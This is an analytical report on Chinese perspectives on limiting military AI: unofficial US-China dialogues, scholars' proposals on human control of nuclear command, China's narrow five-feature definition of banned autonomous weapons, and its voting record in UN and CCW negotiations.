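The Chinese case for limiting military AI is easy to find because many of the people who make it want foreigners to hear it. Most are diplomats and university scholars, who risk little by warning publicly. Chinese defence journals are a useful check on this public case because officers and engineers write there mainly for one another. Many of these writers share the scholars' fears, but most still want China to develop military AI faster.

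### The first warnings

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who was then vice-chair of the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee, told China's largest international relations conference on 15 July 2018 that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened mankind. Gregory Allen's study for CNAS quotes her as saying, "We believe that we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI." She also said China wanted a leading role in creating norms. In the remarks Allen quotes, she doesn't mention a treaty or a particular weapon.

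Allen heard more specific fears in private. One official told him AI "will lower the threshold of military action", since a government that risks no soldiers may be more willing to attack. Others worried that countries had no agreed norms for using AI weapons, so one side could misread the other and escalate by mistake.

The PLA think tank scholar who favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" was speaking at a private round table during the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua University hosts in Beijing. He expected such mechanisms to be uniquely difficult to create because AI "is low-cost and can be disseminated easily and cannot be monitored easily". Allen did not name him or his institute, so readers can't tell whether he had any support inside the PLA.

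In September 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential government think tank, published a white paper on AI security. Allen cites it as a call to avoid arms races. In the translation in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), that call is a single phrase, "avoid an AI arms race between countries", in a list of ethical aims that also includes keeping AI consistent with human values. CAICT's researchers also wanted the governments of major countries to set up a dialogue on AI, but they wanted China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition" too. The translated passages contain no plan for preventing an arms race.

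According to Allen, Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba, said at the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos that he was concerned global competition over AI could lead to war. Ma had no say in military policy. Allen had the impression, based on limited evidence, that Chinese AI researchers worried less about the subject than Western ones did.

### Rules instead of a ban

By December 2020 Fu chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and had spent 15 months in unofficial talks with Americans. Her counterpart was John Allen, a retired US Marine general and then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Each wrote an essay about the talks, and they published both under the title *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020).

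Fu thought countries would struggle to agree on a total ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves, and she considered militarization "all but inevitable". She preferred to hold AI weapons to existing international law and to agree on "off-limits areas" for them. Zheng quotes her in *China-US relations* as saying that "we need to find an appropriate governance path".

Her reasons were mostly technical. An AI weapon might hit more than its commander intended and so widen a war. Another country could contaminate a reconnaissance system's training data, and officers might then send forces against a threat that didn't exist. She also thought machines were bad at assessing whether an attack was necessary or proportionate, so human commanders had to decide.

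The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale from "semi-automated" to "fully automated", to make it easier to define the role of people at each level. Fu's essay doesn't explain what the steps mean. Without shared definitions, one government might call a drone "conditionally automated" because an officer chose its search area, while another might call the same drone "highly automated" because nobody approved the strike.

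Fu went further on command software and wanted countries to prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would rule out every command tool the PLA is developing, because no software can bear responsibility. She didn't explain how to apply the rule.

### What defence writers fear

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a CSET study, looked for similar fears in 58 articles published in these journals from 2016 to 2020. The articles were by PLA officers, defence industry engineers and academics at leading universities. The study recorded how these writers expected AI to affect military capabilities and strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first.

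The Chinese writers were optimistic about AI as a weapon and expected it to improve detection and targeting and lower the cost of deploying force. The official in Gregory Allen's account had feared much the same effect.

They were pessimistic about stability, most often arguing that AI could make miscalculation or escalation more likely and could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried in particular that American AI would overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose Chinese command systems or leave Beijing less time to respond to an attack. The American systems that worried them included the AGM-158C, an anti-ship missile that uses AI, and software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks.

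Some of this fear came from bad information. CSET found that the writers tended to overestimate American military AI, at times by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap," when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The writers often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up Chinese research rather than for restraint.

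Sam Bresnick told Lawfare that people kept assuring him China cared less than America about the risks of AI, so he spent about six months reading Chinese journals to find out. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), he reports that almost every paper he read on the subject argued that AI would make escalation harder to control. Writers at the National University of Defense Technology expected large-scale military use of AI to increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises, and scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force agreed. Others feared that autonomous weapons could push two sides toward "infinite escalation".

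These views conflict with most Chinese theory on military crises, which holds that China can control escalation and even benefit from it. If the journal writers are right, a risky manoeuvre near an American ship becomes more dangerous once both navies rely on AI. Bresnick warned that the articles are not authoritative PLA guidance, and he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach.

Nuclear risk is a recurring theme. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites a 2019 magazine article by Luo Yi on how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, and a 2021 PLA Daily article whose title called AI a key variable for global strategic stability. He also cites a 2022 article on AI and stability in which Zhang Dongdong argues that opaque systems add to the uncertainty in a crisis because neither side can predict what the other's will do.

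*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that caution of any kind was rare in its 140 articles by Chinese defence writers, most of which urged China to act quickly. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University warned that if China fell behind in this stage of warfare, it might never catch up. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few who advised against haste, but they were worried about "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" inside the PLA rather than about starting a war.

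The studies chose their articles differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Bresnick's finding concerns papers that discussed escalation, while the study of 140 articles included any whose title contained the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military". RAND's 2026 review of PLA journals found little attention to escalation, which suggests that many technical writers never raise it. The share of PLA officers who worry about escalation is unknown.

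### Testing the arguments

AI could plausibly make attacks easier to order, but using machines without crews can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people over it would be disproportionate. The official's fear applies best when one side risks machines and the other risks people. If drones kill a defender's soldiers, the defender has no reason to respond mildly just because the attacker lost nobody.

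A Chinese patrol drone could misread its sensors and turn towards an American destroyer, whose crew would be unable to tell a software fault from an order to attack. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of such accidents. She published her argument with replies from American and Chinese colleagues. One of them, Sun Chenghao, agreed that the probability was "incalculable" because there is too little data on real military failures.

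Every military has a reason to test its own AI, with or without an agreement, because the systems could be hacked or prove unreliable. An agreement would help if competition led countries to skip the tests, as some of the Chinese writers in Bresnick's review feared it would.

Advocates of limits fear that machines will act before leaders can think, but acting before the enemy can is one of the PLA's main reasons for wanting AI. A country that slowed down alone might lose a battle, so both sides would have to slow down together. That is easiest to imagine for nuclear decisions, as long as each government is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. It would then gain little from launching a few minutes earlier.

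Fu and the PLA scholar both worried that military AI would spread, and Fu's reason was that hackers could get it. CSET's writers worried instead that Chinese advances would leak abroad, and they reported steps to keep technology from the United States. That concern leads to secrecy, which makes arms control harder. Chinese companies' exports of armed drones also weaken the argument for limits.

The Party's insistence on commanding the armed forces should give Beijing its own reason to keep people in charge, since a program that can start a fight by itself weakens that command. This is mostly an inference from Party doctrine, but Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, comes close to saying it. Jiang (2026) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that human control of nuclear weapons should stop "other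 people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions and secure the leadership's "absolute control". This motive is dependable because it doesn't require trust in Washington. But China can keep its own weapons under central command without a treaty, and that command is compatible with using drones that attack whatever they find in a zone Beijing has approved.

Chinese officers may find the argument about nuclear retaliation the most persuasive, because it concerns China's own survival. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it depends more on hiding them. Yuan, drawing on a 2025 article that Jiang wrote with Ding Yi, explains that American AI could help find Chinese launchers on land and at sea and improve American missile defences. Because China would gain from limits on these uses, its interest in them is credible, but Washington also has a reason to be wary.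 A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would not protect the launchers, because American sensors could still find them.

### Can anyone check?

The PLA scholar's doubt about monitoring has become more important since 2018. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show whether a drone on a runway needs permission to fire, and engineers could remove that requirement with a software update. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who replied to Sisson, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software may serve civilians and soldiers, and two military drones may differ only in their code. Governments would be reluctant to show inspectors that code because it might also reveal how to defeat the weapon.

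Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist in Shanghai who takes part in talks with Brookings, said in 2025 that countries had spent years negotiating norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but couldn't verify what others did and ended up accusing one another. He thought technical work on AI safety was a better place to start, because no government wants to lose control of its own systems.

Jiang admits that his proposals "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances", but he thinks doing nothing would be worse. He adds that scholars still know little about how extensively each country uses AI for military purposes.

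Verification matters less when a government has its own reasons to keep a promise. Neither Beijing nor Washington wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep people in charge of launches even if nobody could inspect its command posts. A limit on autonomous drones would be much harder to trust, because a navy facing heavy jamming would be tempted to break it, and the enemy might not find out until the drones attacked.

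### How an unofficial dialogue works

Unofficial talks, often called "Track II", let scholars and former officials discuss matters that their governments are not ready to negotiate. The series between Brookings and Tsinghua grew out of a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in July 2019. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that Brookings then asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold a regular dialogue. The teams first met in Beijing in October 2019, then in Munich in February 2020, and then online because of the pandemic. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation.

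The organizers kept the talks private at first and published nothing for more than a year. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on its understanding of particular topics. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, thought the memos on how AI systems fail were among the most useful. They showed each team that the other understood the dangers. This matters because either side has an excuse to cut corners if it believes the other's engineers don't understand them.

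The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which the machine that caused the accident could have belonged to either country. At in-person meetings, Chinese and American experts sometimes played on the same team. Lu recalled that almost everyone kept returning to the need for human control. He came away convinced that countries should hold back in developing and using military AI, and that rules were urgently needed.

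Vocabulary was another problem, so the teams wrote parallel lists of definitions, one Chinese and one American, which became Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). They added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The work is slow, but Xiao took encouragement from the five official nuclear powers, which she said needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms. Dong Ting of CISS said the exercise was useful even without agreement. Comparing ideas of "meaningful human control", for example, helped each team see why the other thought differently.

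Participants don't speak for their governments, let alone their armed forces. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans in the talks were still waiting for similar documents from China. Xiao said the teams had met their original aims, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

### Jiang's proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi and Donald Trump were due to meet in Washington, Sisson and Jiang set out American and Chinese views in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wanted explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and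 healthcare.

Sisson mainly proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, which would still allow a general to order one. Jiang had gone further in his May paper, suggesting that the two countries explore a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems at all, including by corrupting its data. He wants the two governments to work out how to recognize and avoid links that also serve conventional forces. Sun doubts that separating nuclear from conventional links is practical, and would put more effort into helping leaders interpret an alarming signal correctly.

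Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that China and the United States couldn't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Sun writes that the person supervising a system often has only a formal or symbolic role, with little chance to intervene. For example, an officer with three seconds to approve a target chosen by software is nominally "in the loop" but can do little more than press the button. Sun would require human control or close supervision for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems run with much less.

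Jiang's third September proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. For example, a Chinese program might detect suspicious traffic and automatically disable the American server it came from. An American program might then treat this as an attack and shut down part of a Chinese network. The exchange may be over before any officer reaches a telephone, so the hotline can't prevent it. But it could still prevent further escalation if one government quickly explained that nobody had ordered its program to act.

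Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline between the United States and China because Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She argues that junior Chinese officers can't take the initiative and that the leadership may need days to agree on a response. A hotline for AI would have the same weakness unless Beijing allowed someone on duty to speak.

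Jiang's May paper proposes a more ambitious step, a ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first agree not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then try to extend the ban worldwide and eventually negotiate a treaty. Russia would be an obstacle, since it has developed a nuclear-armed uncrewed torpedo called Poseidon.

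He also reports that some Chinese experts think a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would reduce the danger from AI, because a country that intends only to retaliate doesn't need to decide within minutes of a warning. The reasoning is sound if leaders believe their weapons would survive and the other side would keep its promise. But China already has such a policy, so Washington would have to make the larger change.

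### Treaties, hotlines and the official line

Few of these people want a binding treaty soon. Sun comes closest to proposing a full programme. He wants the major technological powers to agree on which military uses of AI are strictly off limits, and to slow an "intelligentized arms race" by giving notice of deployments and reporting on operations afterwards. Binding rules would follow once the countries had built enough trust.

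Xiao puts more weight on trust. She describes the rivalry over AI as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Her remedies include sharing safety practices and keeping official channels open during a crisis. She too calls for "red lines", but she means sensitive areas where the two countries can't cooperate, whereas Sun means uses of AI that both should give up. Both took part in the Tsinghua dialogue, and their different uses of the phrase are a good reason for the glossary.

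Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at a lecture at Tsinghua on 30 June 2026 that China and the United States should lead the rule-making on military AI instead of waiting for Europe (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Yang doesn't specify which rules Zhou wanted.

| Person | Position | Main proposal | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Chenghao | Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue | Forbidden military uses of AI and notice of deployments | Political agreements first, binding rules later |
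| Tianjiao Jiang | Fudan University | Protection for nuclear command systems | Pledges and hotlines, with one treaty as a long-term aim |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister, Tsinghua | Off-limits areas and graded levels of autonomy | International norms |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua | Shared safety practices and open channels | Mostly confidence-building measures |
| Shen Jian | Ambassador for disarmament | Human control of weapons | Government position |

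Shen Jian, by contrast, was stating his government's policy when he told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that weapons should remain under human control. Beijing also complains that other countries use AI safety as a pretext for restricting technology. Dong Jun's call for rules at the Beijing forum in September was also official, since he was a serving minister. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had a different emphasis that month, writing that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

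The scholars' work overlaps with the official line, but Jiang's proposed phased ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles and Sun's proposed notice of deployments would both require Beijing to make new commitments. Neither man asks the PLA to cancel a particular weapon. In his May paper, Jiang criticizes American cyber operations, the Starlink satellite network and Trump's planned missile shield, but no Chinese military programme.

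## Which weapons would China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons cover?

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats in Geneva announced that they wanted a new agreement banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. This remains one of the most concrete limits on military AI that Beijing has proposed. But China had defined such weapons two days earlier, in a position paper for the CCW talks, and its definition leaves out most weapons that choose their own targets.

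### Five features

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reproduce the text alongside other official definitions. China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
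- **Impossibility of termination:** once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The 2018 wording leaves some doubt about whether a weapon needs all five listed characteristics, because China wrote that these weapons "should include but not be limited to" them. The natural reading is that every such weapon has all five and perhaps others, and requiring others would make the category even smaller.

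It is also possible that the drafters were listing concerns, not setting strict conditions. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that the drafters' paper also raised concerns about whether these weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and urged countries not to use them indiscriminately against civilians. Those would be odd concerns to raise about weapons that are indiscriminate by definition. But in 2022 China proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", which supports the strict reading.

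### A ban on use

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, reported that the Chinese delegation stressed that its proposed ban was "limited to use only". A country could therefore develop, build and stockpile the weapons under the ban. The ban would also have allowed a Chinese air force contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania points out that the air force published details of the contest on the day the delegation's position was announced.

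The position paper emphasized AI's importance to development and opposed any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology".

A ban on use alone can still have some value. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production, and it helped establish that gas was unacceptable. But several countries kept large stockpiles for decades, partly because they feared others would break the rule.

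China was inconsistent about whether it wanted a treaty. In December 2016 it supported a binding agreement on the use of these weapons, modelled on the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, to "fill the legal gap". In its April 2018 paper, China dropped that request and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms applied. Two days later, its delegation again called for a new protocol.

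The laser protocol, which CCW states adopted in 1995, forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid them to develop such lasers, so China's distinction between use and development had a precedent.

### From "lethal" to "unacceptable"

China's next major paper was about military AI in general. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, presented it at a CCW review conference in December 2021. The state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported that it was China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI. In the paper, China urged countries to keep weapons under human control and to avoid weaponizing AI in ways that could lead to indiscriminate killing, according to China Daily. Li also said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported.

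The Next Web (2021) objected that the paper did not restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. A strict rule on human control could restrict them. But if the rule only required an officer to approve the mission before launch, the machine could still choose whom to attack.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the five features with only small changes in wording, such as "indiscriminate killing" in place of "indiscriminate effect". The definition of autonomy stayed the same. The more important change was that the five features now described only "unacceptable" lethal autonomous weapons, whereas in 2018 they had defined lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. China also invited more precise criteria for autonomy and evolution, the two features that depend most on technical judgement.

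The proposal classed all other autonomous weapons as "acceptable", meaning they would always be under human control and comply with the laws of war. They could be highly autonomous, but people would have to be able to suspend them "at any time". China wanted international law to ban the unacceptable weapons and each country to set its own rules for the acceptable ones.

Some weapons fit neither category, and the paper contains no rule for them. An example would be a drone that attacks only tanks and whose software never changes, but that nobody can recall after launch. It falls outside the unacceptable category because it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns, and outside the acceptable category because nobody can suspend it.

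The 2022 paper again suggested following the laser protocol, this time to "prohibit such weapons systems". It did not repeat that the ban would cover only use, but it did not clearly extend the ban to development either. It called for "self-restraint" in research and development, which each country would interpret for itself.

By March 2026 China had not relaxed the requirement for all five features, according to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control and submitted a short paper to the CCW. The CCW submission, *Working paper* (2025), contains general principles such as "AI for good" and compliance with humanitarian law, but it neither lists the five features nor proposes a ban on any weapon. It mentions the 2021 paper as one of China's contributions but not the papers of 2018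 or 2022. These omissions are weak evidence of a change in policy, because much of the document is about landmines and aid.

In October 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China would support negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Countries would first have to agree on how to describe the weapons and which ones to regulate. The definition therefore affects both what a treaty would ban and when negotiations could begin. China submitted no working paper to the CCW's expert group in 2026, according to the UNODA document list, so the 2022 paper is still its most detailed proposal.

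### Three test cases

Three invented weapons show what the definition would cover.

A loitering munition circles for up to 40 minutes, looking for radars. It dives on the first one it recognizes, without needing an operator's approval, but an operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

In the second case, an officer sends 40 drones to search an area ten kilometres square and destroy any armoured vehicles they find. The drones divide the targets among themselves, and nobody can recall them.

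The third weapon hunts radars for a week without contacting its base. It retrains its own software as it goes, and nobody can recall it either.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Learns beyond expectations | In China's ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort command | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swarm in a set area | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
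| Self-learning weapon that still attacks only radars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-learning weapon that attacks anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The anti-radar munition is fairly easy to classify because its operator can stop it. But if designers let it continue after jamming cuts off contact, nobody can suspend it "at any time", as China's description of acceptable weapons requires. The ban still would not cover it, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

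The table's assumptions about the swarm favour including it in the ban. Some governments would count the officer's choice of area and target type as human control, and a real swarm would probably have a recall signal or a time limit. Even without those, the ban would not cover the swarm, because it distinguishes between targets and its software stays the same.

Both the munition and the swarm match the PLA's definition of an AI weapon. Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines such a weapon as one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets".

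The self-learning weapon would be hard to classify under any definition because it may change during the mission. Suppose it learns that radars often stand next to diesel generators and starts attacking generators, including one behind a hospital. It could distinguish between targets at launch but not by the fifth day. A lawyer reviewing it before launch could conclude that it lacked the fourth feature in China's definition, and nobody would discover the mistake until after it had attacked the hospital's generator.

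### Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal

The fourth feature also makes the ban largely redundant, because using the one weapon in the table that China would ban is already illegal. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. China accepted these obligations when it joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which also requires countries to review new weapons for compliance.

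China's proposed ban would not make the law much clearer. Governments might argue for years about whether a particular machine was indiscriminate, and a treaty could shorten the argument by naming a category of banned weapons. But to apply China's category, they would still have to agree that the machine was indiscriminate, and then establish the other four features.

Armies also seem to have little reason to want such a weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon able to change its own program in the field almost certainly could not pass the tests that armed forces must carry out before using it. Kania expects PLA commanders to insist on central control, which would give them another reason to avoid it.

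### Useless, or a first step?

Gregory Allen called China's definition "bizarrely narrow" in his 2019 study for CNAS and said it would make a ban "both unnecessary and useless". The test cases largely support him, since the law already forbids the use of indiscriminate weapons and the ban leaves out the autonomous weapons that armies have reason to build. Allen added that the proposal had won China favourable press coverage without requiring it to give up its own military AI.

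Other governments have also chosen narrow definitions of autonomous weapons. In 2016 France defined them as weapons that have no communication link to the chain of command and can probably learn, and said that they did "not currently exist". Britain's definition required a machine that could understand "higher-level intent", though Britain has since softened its definition. Taddeo and Blanchard criticize such definitions because they focus on imaginary weapons and leave out the ones that countries are developing.

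The Dutch definition of 2017 was more practical. It covered weapons that select targets matching set criteria and that nobody can stop after launch, so it would have included the swarm. None of these three governments required the weapon to be indiscriminate, and that requirement is a large part of the reason China's definition is so narrow.

The best defence of China's approach is that a narrow ban could win agreement that a broad one could not. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Under the broad definition that the Pentagon and many campaigners use, autonomous weapons include missile interception systems and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Lundgren and Wood note that such weapons have existed for decades. A country whose navy relies on automatic missile defences would not accept a ban on those defences. Countries could instead ban the worst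 weapons first and write rules for the rest, as the laser protocol banned blinding lasers but not other military lasers.

Seven European countries proposed a similar division in 2022. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. China's division into acceptable and unacceptable weapons was not unusual, but the European ban would have covered weapons even if they were not indiscriminate and could not learn.

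This defence is convincing for the two-part structure but less so for China's version. If the ban covers almost no weapons, nearly all the limits have to come from the rules for the remaining weapons, and China would leave those rules to each country. Its requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time could be a serious limit, especially when communications are jammed, but a government could interpret it loosely. Kania also warned that a ban this narrow might implicitly legitimize the autonomous weapons it leaves out.

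A first ban could be narrow and still cover weapons that armies might want. One option is to ban weapons that are lethal, autonomous and have at least one of the other three features. The loitering munition would remain legal because it has none of those three. The swarm would be illegal until its designers added a way to stop it, and the self-learning weapon would be illegal even if it still attacked only radars. Major powers might reject this ban, but it would at least apply to weapons they could build.

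The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has already separated some of these features. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) prohibits the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons whether or not they learn. This prohibition largely repeats existing law. The draft recommends, rather than requires, two safeguards. People should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or the weapon should have a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Weapons also should not significantly change their mission through real-time learning without human intervention.

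In September 2026 the group agreed by consensus on a working definition that is much broader than China's. Lundgren and Wood quote it as covering systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death and without intervention by an operator. China, a party to the convention, did not block the text. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system is still included if people specify a class of targets and the system decides which of them to attack, so the swarm would be included.

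The new definition shows that countries could agree on a description broader than China's. But it describes the weapons under discussion, and countries could still decide to prohibit only a few of them, so it does not mean China has agreed to ban the swarm.

### The Red Cross alternative

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a broader ban, covering autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and limit, as well as those that target people. It would also limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a legitimate target while it carries troops, but a weapon launched then might arrive after the troops have left.

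Under these rules, the loitering munition could still target radars and the swarm could still target armoured vehicles, provided that their users could predict and limit the effects. Reprogramming either weapon to target soldiers would make it illegal. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that such weapons might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. A drone that can recognize a uniform may not be able to tell that the person wearing it is surrendering.

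The self-learning weapon would be illegal at launch if its users could not foresee what it would learn to attack, whether or not it later hit the generator behind the hospital. This is a major advantage over China's definition, although governments would still disagree about how predictable a weapon must be.

Part of the Red Cross proposal also repeats existing law. The ICRC says that its rule against unpredictable effects puts the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The proposed ban on targeting people goes further, because soldiers are normally lawful targets and no current treaty forbids all autonomous weapons from attacking them. Armies that want to use drones against infantry are also likely to resist it more.

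The ICRC repeated its call for both prohibitions in November 2026, Anews reported, after CCW members gave themselves two years to develop an agreement. In its 2022 paper, China asked the expert group to distinguish between autonomous weapons that attack equipment and those that attack people, but did not propose banning the second kind.

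## How has China acted in international negotiations on military AI?

China has accepted recent consensus agreements on autonomous weapons but has avoided most commitments that go further. At the UN General Assembly, it has usually abstained in votes on autonomous weapons, and it also abstained on AI in nuclear command. It signed the declaration of the first international summit on responsible military AI but not those of the next two.

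None of these texts binds China, because General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and the summit declarations are voluntary. CCW members can make binding law and are still discussing whether to do so.

### The record since 2023

Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, to which every UN member belongs, and then to the full Assembly. The two vote totals often differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The table gives votes in the order for, against and abstaining. "Did not oppose" means that a country voted for the resolution, abstained or was absent.

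| Date | Text | Result | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hague summit declaration | About 60 countries signed | Signed | Signed |
| December 2023 | Assembly: autonomous weapons | 152-4-11 | Abstained | For |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit declaration | About 60 countries signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| December 2024 | Assembly: autonomous weapons | 166-3-15 | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
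| December 2025 | Assembly: autonomous weapons | 164-6-7 | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | Assembly: AI in the military domain | 167-5-5 | Almost certainly for | Against |
| December 2025 | Assembly: AI in nuclear command | 118-9-44 | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit declaration | 35 countries signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| September 2026 | CCW expert group's text | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |
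| October 2026 | First Committee: autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against | Did not oppose | Against |
| November 2026 | CCW two-year mandate | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |

### Votes on autonomous weapons

The first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, expressed concern about an arms race but only required the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. The First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with China among the eight countries that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia voted against it and complained that it would undermine the CCW's expert group. China also wants to keep the subject in the CCW, which may explain why it abstained.

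In December 2025 the General Assembly called on CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The concern about the CCW is a weaker explanation this time, because the resolution left the drafting there. The mention of negotiations may have mattered more, since China says it will support them only under certain conditions. China may also have disliked that the Assembly encouraged countries to hold further exchanges on the broader problems these weapons raise.

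In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for negotiations on an agreement. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China is not on that list, but it is unclear from the list whether China voted yes or abstained. A yes vote would be a significant change from a year earlier, when China abstained on a softer text.

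### AI in the armed forces and in nuclear command

China was more supportive of the 2025 resolution covering military AI in general, and almost certainly voted for it. China was not among the five opponents (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) or the five abstainers (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia), and its delegation voted on other disarmament texts at the same meeting.

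Supporting this resolution required little of China. The Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments could discuss the risks and opportunities of military AI and the rules that others had proposed. It did not ask any country to give up a weapon or reveal how its systems worked. Military AI also extends well beyond autonomous weapons to uses such as intelligence analysis and logistics, so a discussion at the Assembly competes less directly with the CCW.

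The resolution Mexico introduced on nuclear command was more sensitive. In it, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China did not. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that nuclear-armed states either opposed the text or abstained, so China was among the 44 abstainers.

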